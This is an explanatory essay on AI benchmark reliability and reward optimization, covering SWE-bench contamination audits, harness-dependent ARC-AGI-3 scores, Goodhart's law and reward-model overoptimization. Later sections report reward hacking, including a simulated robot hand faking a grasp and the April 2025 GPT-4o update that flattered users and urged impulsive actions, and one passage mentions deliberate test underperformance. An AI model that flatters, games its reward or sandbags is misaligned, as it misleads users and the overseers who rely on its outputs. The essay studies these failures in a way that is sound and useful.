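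Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a provider may test at once, for example to three. They also asked it to sample and retire models by the same rules for everyone, and to list the models it had removed. Publishing every score would probably help most, because the main problem was that the public knew less than the entrants did. Blum and Hardt's Ladder addresses a different problem, and protects a leaderboard by telling entrants less.

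### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks don't seem to need voters, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model has to change the code of an open-source project in response to a real bug report or feature request. The model can't see the tests that will grade its work. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to check 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies began to report scores on it regularly when they launched models.

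OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that were not in the task description. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features that the task description did not include.

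About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, were flawed. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84 per cent, and the record at the time was 80.9 per cent. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in problems that a good programmer would also fail.

A model that remembers a task's original solution can pass hidden tests even when they require something the task description doesn't mention. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned an option that developers had added in a later version of the software. The hidden tests required this option, but the task description didn't ask for it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record had risen in the previous six months, though OpenAI didn't show that the model had remembered the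 solutions to all of them.

OpenAI tested how far the problem went by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. Gemini could recite a task's description and the exact correction when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark had been in a model's training data.

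The two faults made each other worse. When tests reject correct work, recalling memorized answers is one of the few ways left to gain points, so contamination helped more with the last points on the benchmark than with the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed to a possible strategic motive for retiring it, since leaked answers can also make rivals look better. But OpenAI's evidence covered its own model, and the company published examples that others can check.

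OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check flagged 200 of the tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation five months after making it.

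A model could score 80 per cent on a benchmark with 30 per cent broken tasks because not every broken task made it fail. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. In others, the models may have guessed the hidden requirement or memorised it.

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to report how people checked the benchmark and dealt with leaks, what hidden requirements its tests contain, and how the model did on any cleaner part of it. OpenAI's two audits fall short of this because OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task. Several companies have meanwhile turned to their own private benchmarks, which are harder to contaminate but can't be checked by anyone outside the company. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 per cent on one of these, Expert-SWE, without saying what it contained or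 how other companies' models did.

### One model, two scores

Even when a benchmark's questions are sound and have not leaked, a model's score depends on the software around the model, called a harness. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between steps. It matters most for agents, which work through a task in many steps.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026 by the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goals. Players have to work out both by experimenting. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this setup understated what the company's models could do. With OpenAI's own harness, which kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed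 long histories, GPT-5.6's score tripled.

ARC Prize then began to report both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives September scores of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapter for OpenAI's system. The adapter also cut the cost of the run from $26,000 to $19,000. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9 per cent figure. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent with an adapter in November and 70.3 per cent with the standard harness.

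Both scores are valid. The standard harness comes closer to comparing the models themselves under equal conditions, while the adapter gives a better idea of what a paying customer would get. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for basing large claims on the higher score. That criticism holds whichever harness is better, because a reader who saw only one score could not know about the other.

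The choice of harness can also change the ranking. According to a November 2026 post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's results page, both models score much higher, and Claude Fable 5.2 is slightly behind with 97.72 per cent.

ARC Prize published the details, but Marie (2026) complained in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that companies often release coding scores with very little information about the harness, instructions or tools. A reader that September who saw only the published figures might have concluded that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better at coding than GPT-6.

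### What a benchmark score can support

Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that general benchmarks lacked construct validity. After 2023, researchers borrowed more of the methods that psychologists use to examine intelligence tests and school exams.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, reduce the matter to a piece of logic. If $M$ is a measurement and $I$ is the conclusion someone wants to draw from it, the step from one to the other needs a set of assumptions $A$:

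$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

A test set that meets the usual conditions is enough to show how a model will do on new cases of the same kind, but stronger conclusions need more assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the conclusion exactly, listing what it assumes, gathering evidence for and against each assumption, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

Ganhotra's imaginary engineering director skips all of these steps, reading that a model scored 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and reorganizing a team around it. The director concludes that the model can handle the company's own bug reports. That assumes, among other things, that those reports resemble the ones in 12 open-source Python projects and that the team would accept code that passes the tests. The director could check both assumptions with a small trial. If the model handled only short, well-described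 bugs, the director could still use it for those.

In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark developers provide this kind of support. They collected 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences, and experts assessed each one using the same list of questions. Roughly half the benchmarks tested an abstract quality, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition. Only about half came with any argument that they measured what they were supposed to. About 38 per cent reused material from earlier benchmarks or exams, which raises the risk of contamination.

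Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. Such tests matter for benchmarks like GPQA. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, points out that GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in three fields of science, and that developers have presented a score of 87 per cent on it as "graduate-level reasoning". With 448 questions, that score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so a one-point lead means very little. Reuel also objects that the questions don't really test reasoning, and adding more questions of the same kind would not fix that.

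*Measuring what Matters* makes eight recommendations. The first two are to define the quality being measured and to test nothing else. For example, a model that can do the mathematics may still fail a mathematics test that requires answers in an unusual format. The other six are to choose tasks that represent the whole subject, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, study the errors, and explain why the test is valid. Most of this would be familiar to readers of Bowman and Dahl's four criteria from 2021. The paper's new contribution is its count, which shows how seldom benchmark builders had followed such advice.

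Another review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's research centre, covered published criticism of benchmarks. They started from well-cited critical papers, followed their references and the later work that cited them, and collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024, almost 55 per cent of them from 2023 or later. Guillaume Chaslot, the former YouTube engineer who had criticized the company's use of watch time, was a co-author.

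They sorted the criticism into nine groups. Some concern workmanship, such as poor records of who labelled the data and how. Others concern incentives, including commercial pressure to hold the top score and the gaming of results. They also note newer worries, such as the possibility that a developer could make a model deliberately underperform on a test. The review shows that researchers in linguistics, economics, sociology and several other fields had independently come to distrust the same practices. It can't show how common any of these faults is, because it started from critics and followed their citations.

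Eriksson and colleagues wrote for policymakers because benchmarks had begun to gain legal force. The European Union's AI Act uses them to help decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" and so face stricter duties. Companies usually want high scores on tests of ability because they attract attention, but a company that wants to avoid regulation might prefer a low score.

### Hardt's defence of rankings

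Moritz Hardt had spent a decade showing how leaderboards, lending rules and engagement measures could fail. In his 2025 book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he set out to explain why benchmarks had nevertheless worked. An article of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems summarizes the argument. It says "All of this is true" of the standard complaints, which include Goodhart's law, bias, exploited annotators and the advantage that benchmarks give to large companies.

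But the field also made enormous progress by competing on benchmarks, and Hardt thinks this needs an explanation. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers ignored the textbook advice against reusing test sets. Quanta Magazine repeated the phrase in its October 2026 interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*.

His explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even when scores do not. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10 mostly agrees with their order on ImageNet, although the two datasets are very different. The order on ImageNet also predicts the order on many other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was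 the same as on ImageNet.

This goes further than the 2019 replications, which copied the original benchmarks as closely as possible. If it is right, much of the criticism of benchmarks for poor construct validity overlooks their usefulness for comparing models. ImageNet's dog breeds were a strange way to define vision, but researchers could still use the benchmark to tell correctly which of two designs was better.

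Hardt doesn't think the defence extends to current language models, and gives three reasons. The first is that developers choose their own training data. ImageNet-era models all had the same preparation for the test, but one language model may have been trained on far more material resembling the test than another. Adding thousands of school mathematics problems to a model's training data will improve its score on a school mathematics test, even if none of the test questions are among them. Hardt compares the models to students, one of whom is weaker but has crammed.

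The proposed remedy is to give every model the same additional training on the same examples of the task before testing it. Suppose model A scores 70 per cent and model B scores 65, but after this training A scores 74 and B scores 80. B was the better model but had received less training relevant to the task. Work from Hardt's group suggests that model rankings that disagree across benchmarks become highly consistent after this step.

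The method suits a researcher who wants to know which model has more potential. It is less useful for choosing a product, because the customer gets the model as it is, including any preparation it had for the test. It also requires training each model further, which outsiders often cannot do with the leading commercial models.

The second problem arises because language models can do many tasks, so leaderboards combine many tests into one ranking. Hardt treats each test as a voter that ranks the models, and the theory of voting says that no method of combining such rankings is perfect. Suppose that model A beats model B on three tests out of five and B beats A on the other two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Someone then adds a weaker model, C, which comes last on the first three tests but falls between B and A on the other two:

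| Model | Ranks on the five tests | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

B is now first, although neither A nor B has changed and C is worse than both overall. This could not have happened if all five tests had ranked the models in the same order. Hardt's general point is that more variety among tests, which critics of narrow benchmarks had asked for, makes the combined ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

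The third problem is that models are overtaking the people who grade them. Developers increasingly use one model to judge another, but such judges favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct a biased judge by comparing some of its verdicts with reliable human ones. However, Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human verdicts. Adding unlimited automatic gradings to 500 expert ones would, at best, make the result about as precise as 1,000 expert gradings would. Developers therefore still need experts who can tell which answer is right.

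Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, thinks that critics and defenders of benchmarks are often arguing about different things. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo argues that a benchmark can guide research without certifying that a system is ready for use. Hutchinson and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2022. Hardt's evidence supports using benchmarks to guide research, but companies that quote scores in launch posts and sales presentations are mostly claiming that their systems are ready for use.

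### Researchers who use leaderboards they distrust

*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, from several subfields. It describes a "near-universal paradox" in which participants deeply distrusted leaderboard rankings but went on using them as a rough guide.

The interviews suggest that these leaderboards had a limited influence on which models researchers chose. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about them, so they are unlikely to have relied on them. Seven chose models mainly on the recommendation of people they trusted, such as colleagues, and one researcher put the share at 90 per cent. Pressure to compare their work with the top-ranked model was common only among those who studied language processing. The sample is small and most participants came through one Canadian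 university, so the results are more useful for describing how researchers think than for estimating how many think that way.

All eight participants preferred leaderboards based on human votes to those based on fixed tests, although *The Leaderboard Illusion* had found serious faults in the best-known leaderboard based on votes. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs to use. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had asked for much the same thing in 2020.

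Companies may rely on scores more than these researchers do. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs that found outside benchmark results had become a routine part of choosing a model. Leaderboards can also influence personal recommendations, since the colleague who recommends a model may have heard of it because it ranked first on one.

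## Training on human approval, 2017 to 2025

Chatbot Arena uses people's votes to rank finished models. AI companies also use such votes to train models, so a language model learns to write whatever people, or a program that imitates their judgments, will rate highly. Safety researchers have worked on this method since 2017. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using a chatbot trained this way, and the chatbot had begun to show faults that critics of engagement metrics knew well. Both groups had already studied recommender systems.

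### Russell's argument about clicks

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used social media as a warning in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of advanced AI. Russell argued that a program that maximizes clicks will change people to make them more predictable, rather than show them what they like. In his account, people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the program pushes its users towards the extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022), a talk at an AI safety workshop, took the passage as its starting point.

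The argument depends on how far ahead the program plans. Suppose a user clicks on 10 per cent of the posts in a feed. Showing the user 20 inflammatory posts would raise that rate to 15 per cent afterwards, but the user would click on only 5 per cent of those 20. A program that maximizes only the chance of the next click will never show them. Over 100 posts, leaving the user alone yields an average of 10 clicks, while showing the inflammatory posts first yields 13. With these numbers, changing the user produces more clicks only if the program plans more than 40 posts ahead.

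Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences to make them more predictable, but doubted that any system was doing so yet. Freitas-Groff argued that making people more predictable is hard, so the gain would probably be lost in noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want. Freitas-Groff also distinguished a change in preferences from a change in information, since someone who discovers a new YouTube channel will click on more of its videos, but their tastes may not have changed. One reply on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Facebook had tested a method that could plan ahead when deciding which notifications to send, although a simpler method might have worked as well.

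The doubts seem justified for the 2010s, especially since studies of real YouTube users found few conversions. But the effect can occur even if the recommender doesn't plan ahead, because a company's staff may select for long-term results themselves by keeping whichever version of the ranking raises use over several months.

Russell also took a more technical approach to the problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, written with Micah Carroll, Dragan and colleagues. Carroll, the first author, later co-wrote the audit of Twitter's feed.

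### Joint work on recommenders

Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon made the case for work on recommender systems to the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety research. They suggested interfaces that let users express more of what they want, and better ways of learning from high-quality feedback. They also suggested media pressure and regulation, which are closer to the metric critique's remedies than to most safety research.

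Both then joined Jonathan Stray and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an alignment researcher, on the 2021 paper *What are you optimizing for?*. Stray and colleagues defined the "recommender alignment problem" as making recommendations serve the goals of users, designers and society, and treated clickbait as one of its earliest examples. They cited Thomas and Uminsky on the short-term bias of metrics. From alignment research they took the idea that a system should treat the metric it receives as evidence of what its designers meant, and keep learning from users what they value.

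A year later Stray led a much larger group. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) had 21 authors, including staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC as well as alignment researchers, lawyers and psychologists. They treated alignment, fairness, well-being and human rights as all concerned with values, without trying to reconcile their vocabularies, and drew up a list of values that about 40 members of the Partnership on AI rated and discussed. They agreed with the metric critique that the values of everyone the design affects should count, including those of people who don't use the platform.

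They also pointed out that a company that stops optimizing for engagement has to optimize for something else, and that a list of harms to avoid isn't enough to decide what a news recommender should show. Critics of engagement often overlooked this. The paper leaves some of the resulting conflicts unresolved. For example, if a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and the user asks for diet videos, respecting the user's control and protecting the user's health require opposite decisions.

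Some employers were uncomfortable with this work. Vendrov and Nixon's employer kept their names off earlier versions of the 2021 paper. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, who worked at Google while writing part of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reports in a footnote that the company delayed the paper because it mentioned YouTube. Some of Google's reviewers would have accepted the same paragraph if it had been about other platforms.

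### How training on a reward model works

A recommender learns to predict clicks and then shows people the items with the best predictions. Training a chatbot on human approval also starts with a prediction, but the company then uses the prediction to change the model that writes the answers:

1. The company takes a language model that has learned to continue text and trains it further on good example answers.
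2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which of two they prefer.
3. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a number, its reward.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, as Chatbot Arena's ratings do, but with a different scale. An answer whose reward is one point higher than another's should win about 73 per cent of the time.

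People need to compare only a limited number of answers, and the reward model can then score millions. This shortcut is both the purpose of the method and its weakness. YouTube's predicted star ratings are a similar shortcut.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring how much harm a flawed reward model does would require repeatedly asking people what they think of the answers, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the results. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

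They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-$n$, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. One request was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high, but the gold model rated that answer well below the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, though. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge.

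Averaged over many questions, the results were very regular. As optimization increased, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the curves that fitted best were

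$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold reward, RL stands for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimization pays off at first, and $\beta$ how quickly it goes wrong.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. That is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the reward there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$:

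| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Here the highest-scoring of 22,000 answers is no better than the highest-scoring of 6, and the highest-scoring of 24 million is no better than the first answer generated. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, so their later experiments, which went up to 60,000, were a test of it. The corresponding peak for reinforcement learning is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

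The regressional calculation can't explain the fall, because with normally distributed noise a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues mostly attributed the fall to extremal failure, in which optimization produced answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. When they posted the work on the forum LessWrong, a reader doubted that the different kinds of failure could be separated so neatly. The reply defended the simplest regressional case and agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

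Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than none. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. A penalty on divergence, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping early. Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model along the way. Using $k$ rounds instead of one would raise the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$ if the coefficients stayed the same from round to round, an assumption they did not test.

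The experiment treated the gold model's verdict as correct by definition, so it did not cover cases where people approve of an answer that only seems to be what they want. In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, for example, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, and the people judging it approved.

### What later experiments added

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this does not remove the problem. With GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality, the reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods. Judges tend to like long answers, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

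In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied the problem outside language tasks. They generated thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids to cross, each with a true reward and a proxy for it. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments.

Karwowski and colleagues explain it geometrically. The possible ways of behaving in such a world form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which the program can climb. As long as the proxy and true reward directions are less than a right angle apart, moving straight in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward. But when the program reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face, which may reduce the true reward even while the proxy reward rises. They derived a rule for stopping before that happens, but it requires the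 designers to know an upper limit on the angle between the two directions.

The open question from 2022 was how much optimization a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence the designers allow. They proved this for a simplified model and checked the part about $M$ with up to 300,000 comparisons. The logarithm makes feedback a slow remedy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. The formula also implies that a designer who allows much more divergence than $\log M$ gets more risk and no more benefit. The data support slow growth better than this exact formula, because for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm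 fitted about equally well.

A course on training from human feedback now teaches that the rise and fall is what usually happens when a training run goes on too long. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes it as "a measurement/metric problem", as a critic of benchmarks might have done.

### Useless or harmful

Neither the riddle nor the grid worlds explain why some proxies survive heavy optimization and others don't. El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang answered this with a very simple model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. The measure is the goal plus an error,

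$$M = G + \xi$$

and optimizing means keeping only the candidates with the highest $M$. They speak of a weak Goodhart's law when further selection is useless for the goal, and of a strong one when it is harmful. Which of the two occurs depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors happen.

A simple example shows why. Half of the answers are good ($G=1$), half are bad ($G=0$), and errors are independent of quality. The table gives the share of good answers among those that score above a threshold. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the power-law errors exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ (for $x$ above 1).

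| Threshold | Normal errors (%) | Exponential errors (%) | Power-law errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87 | 73 | 89 |
| 3 | 94 | 73 | 77 |
| 5 | 99 | 73 | 66 |
| 10 | over 99.9 | 73 | 58 |

Suppose a good answer is worth 1 point, a bad one is worth 0, and the score adds an error to that value. To reach a threshold of 10, the good answer needs an error of 9 and the bad one needs an error of 10. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9, so nearly every answer that passes is good. If they follow a power law, the two errors are almost equally common, so a good answer is hardly more likely to pass than a bad one. The exponential distribution lies between these cases, because each extra point of error reduces the probability by the same factor.

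Even a high correlation between a measure and a goal may offer little protection, depending on how the errors are distributed, which few people who choose a metric know. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for power-law errors, a measure that has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal becomes risky when it is used to select less than the top 14 per cent of candidates. With normally distributed errors and the same correlation, the limit is about one candidate in 50 billion.

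Even the power-law column only falls back towards 50 per cent, the share expected from picking at random. As long as errors are independent of quality, too much selection loses the gains but does no worse than random picking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that too much selection can do unlimited harm if the worst options also have the most extreme errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspected that recommenders create errors of this kind by changing their users, and illustrated this with a simulated user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has recently seen. The measure underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, when 56,539 was possible. The score was so low partly because the simulated user's satisfaction drops sharply with even a small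 mismatch, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the example as compelling evidence about real platforms.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Adrien Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that error and goal are independent. They reserved "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its lowest possible value, so the power-law column above would count as weak. The normal column is "benign", because the goal keeps improving even though the measure becomes less and less informative about differences among the top candidates. For normal errors, the result is still benign when error and goal depend on each other, as long as the goal varies more than the error.

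They constructed a case with heavy-tailed errors in which low values of the goal produce the largest errors. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster with a thinner tail, because when extreme errors are rarer, only the very worst candidates still produce them. In their formula, the expected goal at a threshold of 10 is about 0.01 for one tail and 0.001 for the next thinner one. To judge whether a proxy is safe, a designer therefore has to know where its errors occur as well as how large they are. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, presented at a workshop on human feedback for alignment, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi examined what makes errors depend on the goal. They concluded that a model that ignores the causal structure of its data can end up misaligned with the goal. Miller, Milli and Hardt had reached a related conclusion about loan and job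 applicants in 2019.

### Goodhart on machine learning

Charles Goodhart joined the discussion in his eighties, with the finance scholar Christopher Hennessy. They modeled a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest data and then applies it to people who know the formula and can alter their data with some effort or expense. They call the resulting error Goodhart bias.

Suppose a lender's formula adds 2 points for each unit of some feature, and changing the feature by $a$ units takes effort that the applicant values at $2a^2$ points. The best choice is to add half a unit, which gains 1 point for effort worth half a point. Every applicant does the same, so every prediction is 1 point too high. The lender can make the predictions accurate again by subtracting 1 point from everyone. Applicants then gain nothing overall from the change, but they all keep putting in half a point's worth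 of effort because anyone who stopped would fall a point behind.

The lender has no reason to care about this waste, which resembles the social burden that Milli and colleagues had measured in credit scoring. Hennessy and Goodhart showed that a planner who cared about it would choose smaller coefficients than the lender. If the formula added 1 point per unit instead of 2, the waste would fall by three quarters. Statisticians already shrink coefficients to avoid overfitting, and Hennessy and Goodhart found that shrinking them also reduces manipulation.

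Their paper belongs with the work on strategic classification and discusses Hardt and colleagues' model and the Kenyan experiment. Karwowski and colleagues then cited it in their AI safety research, noting that they were studying a program in training rather than people who face a formula. By 2023, both groups were therefore drawing on Goodhart, although the manipulators in his model were human.

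### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT combined the two settings, since its users' reactions were both a product metric and a training signal. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week. Users soon complained that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

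OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

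Changing the relative weights of the signals can change which answer ranks first, even when every signal stays the same, as with Facebook's comment weights.

OpenAI's automatic tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on the list of things they were checking, and some worried more about its tone and style. OpenAI trusted the automatic tests and the A/B test over the expert testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

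The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The software developer Simon Willison found it thin and much preferred the longer account of 2 May, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025). The longer account is unusually frank, but it is still the company's own early assessment. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery that signal caused. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article for machine learning practitioners, presents the signal as the main cause, a firmer claim than OpenAI's own wording.

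### Two ways of reading the failure

Nearly every element was familiar from the engagement debate. A company took a button press as a sign of value, tested the change over a short period, and gave a favourable metric more weight than what people had noticed while using the product. OpenAI's account also supports Milli, Belli and Hardt's decision to base their Twitter model on a button for negative feedback. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, while user feedback as a whole can favour agreeable answers.

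Safety researchers could recognize this as reward hacking, since flattery earned the model reward that its designers had not intended to give. But it differs somewhat from the failure that Gao and colleagues measured, because the real users in the April 2025 A/B test liked the answers, while the gold model that served as the true judge in the earlier experiment gave over-optimized answers low scores. A more accurate reward model, trained on more thumbs ratings, would have predicted users' approval better and might have led to more flattery. The error lay in the gap between what people approve of and what they want, which the gold model had left out.

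That limits how much the remedies from the reward model experiments can help. Stopping early, allowing less divergence or collecting fresh comparisons all help when the reward model wrongly predicts what people will say. They would have reduced the flattery only by reducing the effect of training in general. Russell's remedy, described in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), goes further: a machine should have no fixed reward function and should remain uncertain about people's preferences. Such a machine would treat a thumbs-up as evidence of those preferences, and as fairly weak evidence if it could account for people's liking for praise. That would require a model of why people press the button, which Milli, Belli and Hardt had found hard to build for Twitter.

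The metric critique's remedies (qualitative evidence, participation and users' considered judgements) are less ambitious and easier to apply. OpenAI promised something close to all of them. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try new versions before release, look for ways to gather "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour, and block a launch because of qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would treat personality problems as seriously as other safety risks, because so many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

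The power to block a launch is the most useful of these promises, because it would have stopped the April update if the company had listened to its testers. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but people who watched flat-earth videos on YouTube were also very satisfied, and a person may be content for years with a chatbot that always agrees with them.
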